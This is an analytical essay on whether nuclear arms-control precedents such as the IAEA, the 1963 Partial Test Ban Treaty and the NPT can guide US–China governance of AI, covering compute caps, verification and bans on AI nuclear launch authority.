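Unlike nuclear technology, AI is general-purpose. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear fission for a state is making bombs. AI has uses across the economy, and even armed forces will mostly use it for purposes other than weapons, such as helping officers make decisions. Its harms therefore depend on how it is used. A bank that refuses loans unfairly and an army that fields an unreliable weapon might rely on similar software, but they need different rules, and governments already have institutions for both.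 Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but they thought in June 2025 that the danger might still be hypothetical. They add that a supply of physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to build, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as they would weapons.

AI also has no ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to a bomb's plutonium or enriched uranium, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China despite American controls. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips eventually, and better algorithms to reduce the need for them. Openly available models only slightly behind the best may also be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only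 while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

The third difference is that even one crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model is simply worse than a new one. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence could change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept".

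They worry that the nuclear comparison encourages people to expect that governments can contain AI, and that it draws effort away from rules that would work. They would rather strengthen bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the United Nations agencies that set standards for civil aviation and telecommunications.

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a 2023 Chatham House commentary by Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, made several of these points two years earlier, after OpenAI's chief executive and the UN Secretary-General had both suggested an agency like the IAEA. It put more weight on fear. Governments created the IAEA and the NPT, they argued, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, whereas in 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They thought talk of extinction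 distracted people from harm that AI was already doing, especially to minorities and other vulnerable groups. They added that nuclear inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium, while software leaves no comparable trace.

Since both articles appeared, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model has made the danger of AI harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though it is still far from a demonstration on the scale of Hiroshima.

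The alternative institutions also suit ordinary commerce better than relations between the United States and China. An American drug regulator has no authority over a Chinese laboratory, and the international rules for civil aviation do not cover military aircraft. Neither kind of body would do much to prevent one army from misreading the other's AI, or both governments from cutting corners to stay ahead.

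For commercial AI, the two sides' proposals are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Afina and Lewis want something like the FDA to release AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. Belfield wants regulators to assess the risks of large models before training and test them before release. A government could do both without deciding whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. So the claim that one approach crowds out the other is plausible for a small diplomatic service or a single UN summit, but Horowitz and Kahn give no example of this happening.

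### What researchers have learned from the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University in Sweden, looked at how researchers use the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports on the risks or governance of AI that draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI, which left 43.

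She sorted them into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a transformative technology.** These works study the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control after the Second World War.
- **International security and strategy.** This group covers races, deterrence and controls on essential inputs, and includes the work by Hendrycks and colleagues.
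- **International institutions and agreements.** Most of the arguments about an "IAEA for AI" belong here, as does NPT+.
- **Safety regulation within a country.** These authors take lessons from nuclear power stations, for example about reporting accidents and making operators prove that a plant is safe.

Hatz concludes that the comparison is often useful even where the two technologies are very different. It gives researchers a developed vocabulary for deterrence and stability. It also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Researchers can also draw warnings from it, and differences between the technologies can be as informative here as similarities. For example, it would be useful to learn that IAEA-style inspections would fail for AI because software is intangible.

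The most important warning here is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one study that Hatz reviews, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Belfield's agreement could look much the same to Beijing, since American allies would write the standards and China would have to meet them to buy chips. A ban on research into chip manufacturing could also look that way, even if China helped to administer it.

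Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so most of their writers presumably thought the comparison worthwhile. Critics who argued for dropping it altogether were less likely to be included, though she does discuss them. Her review is good evidence that the comparison has several uses, but it does not show that a treaty modelled on the NPT would work, and she does not claim that it does.

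### Comparing weapons or comparing chips

The two sides disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Critics often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and they can easily show that the two differ. Belfield and others compare AI chips with uranium, and claim only that both technologies need a scarce input that governments might control. Afina and Lewis call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because companies design it for mass use. That may be true, but it does not answer Belfield, because enriched uranium also has an ordinary commercial use in power stations. The IAEA exists largely because governments wanted to permit that use while preventing the use of uranium in weapons.

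Supporters of the nuclear model sometimes switch comparisons too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare superintelligence with the bomb to show how much is at stake, and chips with uranium to show that control is possible. They need separate evidence for each claim, because AI could be catastrophic even if nobody could control the chips.

The two sides do disagree about chips, because Horowitz and Kahn directly address the comparison with uranium. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the specialised goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By that measure, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Horowitz and Kahn reply that the concentration will not last. Both may be right, and what matters then is whether the concentration lasts long enough to negotiate an agreement and put it into effect.

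Two features of AI make the comparison with uranium weaker than Belfield's figures suggest. First, physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but MIRI's own draft estimates that the computation needed for a given AI ability has been falling threefold a year. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This supports controlling chips today, but it doesn't show that a fixed limit on computation would still hold back the same abilities in five years. Second, a finished model can be copied, and Hatz notes that even leading supporters of chip controls see no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights.

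The two sides also have different AI systems in mind. Horowitz and Kahn are writing about the technology that companies and armies use now, while MIRI's team is writing about a technology it hopes nobody will build. Horowitz and Kahn's concession about superintelligence matters because, if a system could give its first owner a lasting advantage, their argument that AI systems differ only in degree would not apply to it, and rules for particular industries would look inadequate. We cannot judge from nuclear history how likely such a system is.

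The nuclear precedent can help with two narrower disagreements, about what made the nuclear treaties possible and about how many states and companies can hold advanced AI. On the first, a study in Hatz's review argues that the superpowers agreed to the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If that is right, good drafting will not produce an AI agreement until Washington and Beijing see their interests similarly. On the second, NPT+ makes sense if only a few states and companies can hold advanced AI, but not if a dozen governments can train a dangerous model or anyone can download one.

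The last question is whether each side could detect cheating by the other. MIRI's draft depends on this most, because a single secret project could defeat its purpose. NPT+ depends on it less because it lets members of the club keep building AI, but they would still need to know whether chips or models were reaching anyone outside the club.

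## The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and a possible AI counterpart

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for eight years about banning all nuclear tests and never agreed. In July 1963 they and Britain took ten days to write the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT), which banned tests everywhere except underground, where neither side could reliably detect them from abroad. The treaty is therefore a natural precedent for anyone who thinks a partial agreement on AI might be possible even though a full one is out of reach.

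### Fallout, experts and a testing pause

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It had the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, though its designers had expected eight million. Fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to the people of a nearby atoll. In another accident, rain carrying debris from a Soviet bomb fell on Japan. According to the history attached to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the public grew alarmed as people learned that fallout reached every region of the world.

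According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised concerns about contaminated food. In 2001, US government researchers tentatively estimated that the fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower worried about the country's reputation, and told his advisers in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

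The two sides disagreed about how to verify a ban. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower in 1956 that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion, so a treaty needed no inspectors. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest bombs. When the Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958 and called on the other nuclear powers to follow, Eisenhower refused but proposed that technical experts study how to verify a ban.

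Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that summer to study how to detect a test using air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

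The experts' report encouraged Eisenhower to offer a one-year pause in testing the day after they finished it. The pause began that autumn, after "many hurried tests", according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study from the American research organisation CNA. It lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. The three powers were close to an agreement that spring, until the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

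On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. The United States began underground tests within about two weeks but resumed atmospheric testing only the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The largest was a 50-megaton Soviet bomb, according to ADST (2016), an oral history association for American diplomats.

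### Three inspections or seven

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived the talks. On the day Nikita Khrushchev, Bulganin's successor, agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles, he wrote that he wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy replied that same day, saying a test ban should be a priority. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the exchange quotes Kennedy's hope for progress "as we step back from danger".

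Underground tests remained the obstacle, because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s they usually spoke of 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the roughly 100 unidentified tremors on Soviet territory each year.

If inspectors chose among those 100 tremors at random and one was a secret test, three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. With ten tests among the 100, the chance of finding at least one would be about 27 per cent with three visits, 53 per cent with seven and 90 per cent with twenty. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but no plausible quota guaranteed that they would catch a cheat.

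By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections and Khrushchev was offering three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, not findings from seismology. A misunderstanding made matters worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had indicated that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that, according to Dean, the only number he had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev seems to have thought he was accepting an American figure when the Americans asked for more.

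Khrushchev also thought inspectors would be spies. Kennedy promised to keep inspections separate from other intelligence gathering, but under Eisenhower the American position had rested partly on the hope that inspectors would open Soviet society to outsiders. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this difficulty, in which an inspection reveals more than whether a government is cheating.

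Doubts about whether tests could be detected also helped opponents of a ban. American data from 1959 suggested that the Geneva experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes, but Burr and Montford say this finding was mistaken. Critics also argued that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Daley writes that the effect was real, but that nobody knew how practical it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test.

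The United States had suggested as early as 1959 that a test ban leave out underground tests. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. In June, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, Khrushchev himself proposed a limited ban, and talks began in Moscow on 15 July. The Soviet side also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two blocs, but the American and British negotiators gave it only nominal support and kept to the test ban. The three delegations had a text by 25 July.

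### The treaty's terms and effects

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It also bans explosions for peaceful purposes because outsiders could not tell them from weapons tests. A country may explode a bomb underground if no radioactive debris leaves its territory. The treaty has no inspectors or monitoring body, so each party relies on its national technical means to check compliance.

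The treaty has no end date. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Any of the three original parties can block an amendment. In 1991, when other members tried to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear that it would block the change.

The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force in October 1963. In April of that year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had argued for energetic testing "in all environments". They dropped their opposition after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

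The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere and fallout declined, which Burr and Montford consider a significant success for public health. The treaty did much less for disarmament, because underground tests became routine and both governments used them to keep developing new weapons. Some of those tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders. American officials identified "technical violations" by the Soviet Union, but an informal understanding kept both governments from complaining in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). This restraint helped the treaty survive the leaks.

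### China's rejection

Kennedy wanted a test ban partly because of China. In January 1963 he told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the negotiations was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). The Soviet Union had fallen out with Beijing and stopped helping the Chinese nuclear programme, and Kennedy believed it would also want to use a treaty to put pressure on China.

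That April the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to make China sign. The options ranged from propaganda campaigns to sabotage, blockade, air strikes and using a nuclear weapon against a selected Chinese target. The Chiefs thought overt force would be unrealistic for the United States alone but more effective with Soviet cooperation.

On 15 July, the day the Moscow talks opened, Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against the Chinese programme. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", and he would not isolate Beijing over the test ban while France was also refusing to join. American officials kept studying possible attacks, including a commando raid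 from Taiwan, but never carried one out.

Beijing guessed that the treaty was aimed at China, although it could not have read Harriman's instructions. On 31 July 1963 it proposed destroying all nuclear weapons instead. As first steps, governments would close their foreign military bases, set up nuclear-free zones and end all tests, including those underground. The *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, an account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents this as a matter of principle. The proposal also served China's interests, since China had no nuclear weapons to destroy and wanted American bases out of Asia.

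A week later the Chinese envoy in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, complained to the American ambassador that the treaty bound the hands of "peace-loving countries" while the United States kept its weapons and its underground tests. He called it a "dirty fraud", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). Washington publicly denied any "collusion against anyone", according to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Khrushchev had refused to collude, but the denial was still misleading because it came only weeks after Kennedy's message to Harriman.

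China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, said that the treaty was meant to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly" and that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing it. It said of the nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." It also promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first, a policy that Chinese diplomats still cite when they decline arms control talks. China never joined the treaty, and it held its last atmospheric test on 16 October 1980.

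China had a serious case against the treaty, whatever its motives. The treaty banned atmospheric tests, which a new nuclear power would want because they cost less, and allowed underground tests, which established powers could afford. Beijing might make the same complaint about a cap on AI training imposed just after American companies had trained the largest models. This time, however, China would be one of the two main negotiators and could refuse a cap that suited only the United States.

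### What made the treaty possible

Fallout was a problem that the public could understand and scientists could measure. Testing caused it even if the weapons were never used, and it harmed the testing country's own citizens. AI has done various harms, but developing a powerful model does not automatically cause anything comparable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks that public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain. But voters there would be asking their governments to prevent a predicted danger, whereas people in the 1950s wanted an existing one to stop.

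The treaty banned tests that each superpower could detect without entering the other's territory. A big AI data centre is also hard to hide, but its outward appearance does not reveal whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one.

The exception for underground tests let the weapons laboratories continue their work. It probably did more than any other clause to win the American military's support, and it is also why the treaty did so little to slow the arms race. An AI agreement would face the same trade-off, because a government will give up an activity more readily if it has another way to get what it wants.

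The Cuban crisis made leaders on both sides more interested in an agreement, but it does not fully explain the treaty. The dispute over inspections continued for months afterwards, and the three powers resolved it only by leaving out underground tests. Khrushchev may also have wanted to isolate China, as Harriman believed. Still, leaders had just experienced the danger they were discussing. Finke cites a report that Kennedy put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be similarly alarmed, pointing to a statement signed by leading figures in both countries' AI communities that compares the risk from AI with nuclear war. But Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, which suggests that he, at least, is not similarly alarmed.

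Only three governments had to agree on the text. France and China stayed out and later tested in the atmosphere, but the treaty was still useful because each test it prevented meant less fallout. The benefit of an AI agreement might not grow so steadily with each new member. If the fear is that someone will build an uncontrollable system, a single outsider could do so even if every member held back.

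Two possible AI treaties meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition in 1963 | Ban on very large training runs | Ban on AI launch authority over nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm shared by both sides | No: training a model releases nothing like fallout | Partly: both fear nuclear war, but no AI system has started one |
| Breach detectable from abroad | Partly: data centres are visible, but their work is not | No: the evidence is software inside a command system |
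| Exception that protects existing programmes | Yes, perhaps too large a one | Yes: all other military AI remains legal |
| Recent scare | Weak: AI hacking has worried both governments | No |
| Few parties | For now | Two could begin, but other states also have nuclear weapons |

### A ban on very large training runs

The closest counterpart to the test ban would cap the amount of computation companies could use to train any one model, but leave them free to improve AI in other ways. Finke notes that such a cap would not stop progress, because developers would still find better data and more efficient methods.

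MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which shows how much the exception might matter. If a cap held companies to a tenth of the computation they would otherwise use, and efficiency kept improving at that rate, they would need only about two years to reach the ability that the cap had denied them. Two years could be very valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer, but the cap would need to be lowered repeatedly to keep the same effect.

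Companies can also improve a finished model without a large new training run, for example by letting it use more computation to answer a question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a good enough proxy for danger. The negotiators in 1963 could at least count on a bomb of any design to produce fallout when it exploded in the atmosphere.

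MIRI's draft tries to close the gap by also banning research into more efficient training. That would make the cap more effective, but it would remove the feature that made the test ban acceptable to the people who built weapons. The draft's training clause, Article IV, would let the Executive Council make exceptions by a two-thirds majority, allowing larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. If the United States and China were the only council members, both would have to agree to every exception.

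An agreement between just those two countries would not hold for long either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both stopped and nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The cap therefore only temporarily meets the condition of involving few parties.

The terms for leaving an AI treaty would matter more than they did in 1963. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began building one, the members could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. But short notice also helps a member that plans to break out. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing two days after announcing it would, while the United States needed months to return to atmospheric tests. A country under a training cap could similarly assemble chips and prepare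 data, then begin a run above the cap on the day its notice expired. Limiting the number of chips in one place would reduce that advantage but make the treaty more intrusive.

Daley considers a weaker bargain in which companies could train models of any size but would have to declare the largest runs in advance and accept monitoring. Both countries would keep their AI programmes, and each would get some warning of the other's progress. He thinks this bargain makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. If the United States did expect that, it would have little reason to give China warning.

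### A ban on AI launch authority

The two governments could instead agree never to let an AI system order the use of nuclear weapons. They already endorsed this principle in Lima, so the main task would be to turn that statement into a treaty that defines its terms. In Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit, the idea of human involvement also covers other military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work.

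A ban on AI control of nuclear launches would not meet the condition that mattered most to negotiators in 1963, verification, because satellites cannot show whether a human or a program makes the final decision. Verification may matter less here than it did for nuclear testing. An undetected test could help a country build a better weapon, so each side had a reason to cheat, but most leaders gain nothing by giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

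The exception is a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can respond. It might want a system that retaliates automatically, especially if its force is small or vulnerable. But such a system deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that built one for deterrence would have a reason to reveal it. The more worrying possibility is that officers with only minutes to decide might gradually come to approve whatever a program recommended, while the government could still claim that a human was in charge.

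A treaty could require that no launch order rest on an automated warning alone, or that officers have independent evidence before they advise a leader. These rules would do more to prevent an accidental war than a ban on giving machines the authority to launch. But they would be harder to agree on, because each government might have to describe its warning system to show that it was complying.

The AI ban is easier than the test ban mainly because it requires the two countries to give up less. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs gave up tests they wanted to carry out. A treaty would still make the promise harder to abandon quietly, and could commit future leaders who might be more tempted to break it, but it would not show that the two countries were ready to limit AI they value.

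### How to find out whether a partial ban is feasible

Following the model of the 1958 conference, experts from both governments could begin by working out the smallest training run each side could detect from outside, how quickly it could detect one, and how often it would raise a false alarm. They could test their methods on data centres whose activity they already knew. If they could detect only runs far larger than the ones that worried them, a cap without inspections would not work.

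They would also need to measure how quickly smaller runs catch up. If models trained below a proposed cap gained the prohibited abilities within a few months, the ban would impose burdens while achieving very little delay. A delay of several years would make the case for a cap much stronger. Governments might use the results to prolong a dispute, as happened at the conference, where one set of mistaken seismic data helped extend the argument over inspections. Daley recommends independent replication and a clear statement of the uncertainty, which would make it harder for opponents to treat every conceivable way of cheating as a decisive objection.

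Good measurements could not make either government want a ban. Asking both to announce large training runs in advance would be an easy way to find out whether they want one, because a government that refused even to announce a run would be unlikely to give one up. On launch authority, the two governments could show they were serious by publishing the common definition of human control that Jiang proposed and stating which steps before a launch it covers.

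## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its bargain, applied to AI

Unlike the test ban, which set the same rule for every member, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has one set of rules for five recognised nuclear powers and another for all other members. It is the obvious precedent if Washington and Beijing want to keep dangerous AI from spreading while continuing to build it themselves.

### What the treaty requires

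The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", or help a non-nuclear state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article limits how many nuclear weapons the five may own.

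Article III requires the non-nuclear members, but not the five, to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA checks on their civil nuclear material. It also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear state for peaceful use unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards.

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. American officials saw a loophole in this before anyone had signed the treaty. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive, 2008) describes a State Department analyst's warning that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", acquiring nearly everything it needed for a bomb, and then leave the treaty and build one. Article X requires only three months' notice of withdrawal.

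In return, Article VI commits all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to succeed.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments began signing the treaty 18 months after that date, so no state could qualify by rushing to test. The five that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

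### Why two rivals wrote it together

Both superpowers had considered spreading nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union promised to help China get the bomb, and the United States thought about sharing weapons with its allies, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account. The Soviet Union quarrelled with China before handing over anything tangible. The American idea continued as the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries.

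The fleet was meant mainly for West Germany. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one reason for it was to make the Germans less likely to press for their own nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Moscow saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb. As long as Washington kept the plan, the two governments could not agree on a treaty.

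China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the problem of proliferation more urgent. The CIA had considered China "near the margin of bare subsistence", and if a country that poor could build a bomb, many others presumably could too. A US government committee warned that an Indian or Japanese decision to build nuclear weapons would probably set off "a chain reaction" of similar decisions in countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt (Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*).

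The two governments compromised in the second half of 1966 (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*). The United States quietly let the fleet proposal lapse and gave West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO committee that discussed nuclear planning. The Soviet Union stopped demanding that the treaty ban an existing NATO arrangement in which allied crews trained to deliver American weapons that would stay under American control unless war broke out. This compromise left the wording of Articles I and II vague. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed North Vietnam.

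The American and Soviet governments did not fear the same countries equally. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was aimed at West Germany and thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". American officials worried a good deal about India. One treaty could serve both governments because it covered all the countries either of them feared might get the bomb.

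### The forecasts, and how much the treaty explains

In March 1963 Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four at the time, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that listed eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

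Only China and Israel had built nuclear weapons by then. India and South Africa followed, though South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. The other four countries on McNamara's list never built any. The list omitted Pakistan and North Korea, which did. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five recognized by the treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The treaty may not deserve the credit for the difference. Writing in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, calls the early NPT a "white picket fence". Many of the countries that worried people most stayed outside it, including India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and incentive to follow.

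Governments then strengthened the barriers to proliferation. Nuclear exporters agreed on a list of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Countries that cheated risked sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these measures. Cost seems to have mattered less, since Pakistan and North Korea managed to pay for the bomb.

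Scholars disagree about how much the treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard, whom the National Security Archive cites, believe there would be many more nuclear states without it. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, grants the wider regime "some successes" but thinks leaders' need to survive politically at home may have mattered more. The question is hard to settle because a government that has already decided against the bomb gives up little by joining, so members' compliance doesn't prove that membership changed their behaviour.

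Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines these explanations. Most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. A minority wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers worked together to coerce them, which was feasible only because the minority was small. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, contrary to earlier studies.

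On that account, the non-proliferation system needed willing members and two powerful enforcers as well as the treaty text, and copying the text for AI would not supply those members or enforcers.

### China's path into the treaty

Beijing at first objected to the NPT much as it had to the test ban, arguing that the treaty protected the superpowers' monopoly. It stayed outside the treaty for more than two decades. During that time it gave Pakistan information on how to design a nuclear weapon, according to CIA reporting described by the Wilson Center. Article I would have forbidden this if China had been a member.

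China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the treaty in March 1992, a few months before France. It joined as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states because it had tested a weapon before the treaty's cut-off date. It did not have to give up any warheads or promise not to build more, and its arsenal has since grown without breaching Articles I or II. China's accession shows that it can accept an unequal treaty when the inequality works in its favour, but is much weaker evidence that it would accept the terms that apply to states without nuclear weapons.

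### The treaty's present strain

The other members have complained about that position from the beginning. Italian officials spoke in 1968 of "second-class status". Matthew Harries, whose work Cameron cites, argues that Article VI was partly meant to soften the humiliation, and that most non-nuclear states signed because they valued the security of having fewer nuclear neighbours more than disarmament.

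By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. The world total has since fallen to about 12,000, but the five nuclear-weapon states can no longer point to the trend to defend their disarmament record. China's arsenal is growing, France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own, and no treaty limits the American and Russian forces. The review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. It was the third in a row to end without agreement.

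A failed conference does not release any state from the treaty, which members made permanent in 1995. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal and then built a bomb. But for more than half a century, the nuclear powers have decided for themselves what their promise to negotiate "at an early date" requires. Governments considering an AI bargain would be foolish to accept a similar promise without deadlines.

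### Who would be the recognised holders of AI?

AI has no event that could serve as a dividing line the way a nuclear test does. A test either happened or it didn't, other countries can usually detect it, and a bomb that worked in 1966 would still be devastating today.

Suppose a treaty recognised a country as a holder if a company there had trained a model above a certain size before 1 January 2027. Other governments might have to rely on the company's own report of the model's size. The threshold would also soon be outdated. As training becomes more efficient, a country outside the group might need only modest resources to match the models that had qualified the holders. If the treaty still denied that country such models, it would be withholding ordinary technology. Raising the threshold to keep up with progress would require somebody to decide when to raise it and by how much.

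The NPT gives little guidance on how to update an AI treaty's threshold. Amending the NPT requires a majority of its members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member that sits on the IAEA's board, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Nobody has ever amended the treaty. That is tolerable when the dividing line is a fixed date in the past, but an AI treaty might need a new threshold every year. Whoever set the threshold could decide which countries counted as holders, so the procedure for changing it could be harder to negotiate than the initial threshold.

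It is also unclear what it would mean for a state to hold AI. According to Hatz, researchers often point out that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years, whereas private companies dominate AI. An American company might train a model in a data centre in the Gulf and sell access to it in Europe. A treaty would have to specify whether the holder was the country where the company, the data centre or the customer was located.

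If negotiators applied Article I literally to AI, it would ban open-weight release of any model the treaty covered, because a company that publishes a model's weights transfers them to any recipient whatsoever. Selling access over the internet might be allowed, because the company keeps the weights and can cut off a customer. This resembles the NATO arrangement that the superpowers agreed not to mention, in which allies could train to use a weapon that stayed in American custody. But a customer can use a model every day, whereas the allies could use the bombs only in a war and with American consent.

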